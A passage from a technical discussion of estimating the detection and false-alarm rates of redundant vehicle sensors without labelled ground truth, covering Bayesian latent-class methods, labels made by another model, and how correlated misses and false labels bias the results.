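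Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, developed a more general method that also allows for false detections. It considers one area around the vehicle, which at each moment either contains an object or doesn't. Nobody records which is the case, but each sensor reports either "object" or "no object". With three sensors, there are eight possible combinations of reports, and the method starts from how often each occurs:

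P(combination) = P(object) × P(combination | object) + P(no object) × P(combination | no object)

Bayesian estimation then finds the detection and false-alarm probabilities that best explain these frequencies. Berk and colleagues want to apply this method to data from whole fleets, which cover far more situations than a labelled test could. They say it finds the correct error rates as long as the model adequately describes the dependence between sensors.

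The number of sensors limits how well the data can check that condition. Three sensors can produce eight combinations of detections and non-detections, and because the eight frequencies add up to one, only seven are independent. Even a model that assumes independent errors has seven unknowns (a detection and a false-alarm probability for each sensor, and the probability that an object is present). Any estimate of dependence therefore has to come from prior assumptions. Five sensors provide 31 independent frequencies, which is enough to estimate some measures of dependence, but the analyst still has to choose their form. If all five sensors miss a rare object, the data are the same as for an empty road.

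Two studies tested the method on real recordings. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compared the method's estimates for five overlapping sensors with labels based on high-resolution lidar and human annotation. The estimates were of the same order of magnitude as the labelled rates but did not match them exactly. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Waymo's public dataset in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*. They could obtain close estimates, but the results were not robust to changes in their procedure's parameters.

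This is a serious limitation for anyone without labels, because only the labels showed which parameters gave close estimates. An estimate accurate only to an order of magnitude is also too coarse for the stopped-car calculation, because the pattern rate is very sensitive to the frame miss rate. The method could still help detect that a sensor has deteriorated or choose which recordings to label.

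### Labels made by another model

Testers can also have a large, slow model label the recordings, then score the vehicle's detector against those labels. Gottschalk and colleagues mention this as a way to reduce the cost of labelling, and suggest comparing the two models' disagreements with real errors on a smaller, properly labelled set. Without such a check, testers would not count objects that both models miss.

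Suppose a recording contains 10,000 objects, of which the detector misses 500 and the labelling model misses 200. The automatic labels then contain 9,800 objects. If the misses are independent, the two models share only 10 misses, so the detector appears to miss 490 objects and the measured miss rate is the correct 5 percent. If they share 150 misses, the detector appears to miss only 350 objects and the measured rate is 3.6 percent. With independent frames, the binomial sum would then give a pattern rate about 60 times too low.

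A labelling model is especially likely to miss the same objects as the detector if engineers trained both on the same data, or trained the detector to imitate the labelling model. Giving the labelling model information that the detector lacked, such as later frames, helps it avoid this. Human annotators make errors too, and if they only correct boxes that a model has drawn, they may overlook the objects that the model missed.

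Labels can also mark objects that don't exist, which has the opposite effect. Suppose two detectors each miss one real object in 1,000, independently of each other, and one label in 1,000 marks an empty patch of road. Both detectors correctly report nothing there, but the test counts this as a joint miss. The measured joint miss rate is then about 10<sup>−3</sup> instead of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the measured correlation is about 0.5 instead of 0. At low miss rates, someone therefore has to check every apparent joint miss by hand before using it to estimate dependence.

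To find the objects that both models missed, people must label a random sample of frames from scratch, without seeing either model's output. In the capture-recapture example, a sample containing 500 real objects would include about 4 that neither detector had found if there were 947 objects in total, and about 30 if there were 1,000. A sample of this size can therefore reveal strong dependence, but showing that the detectors jointly miss fewer than one object in a million would take three million independently labelled objects without a joint miss.
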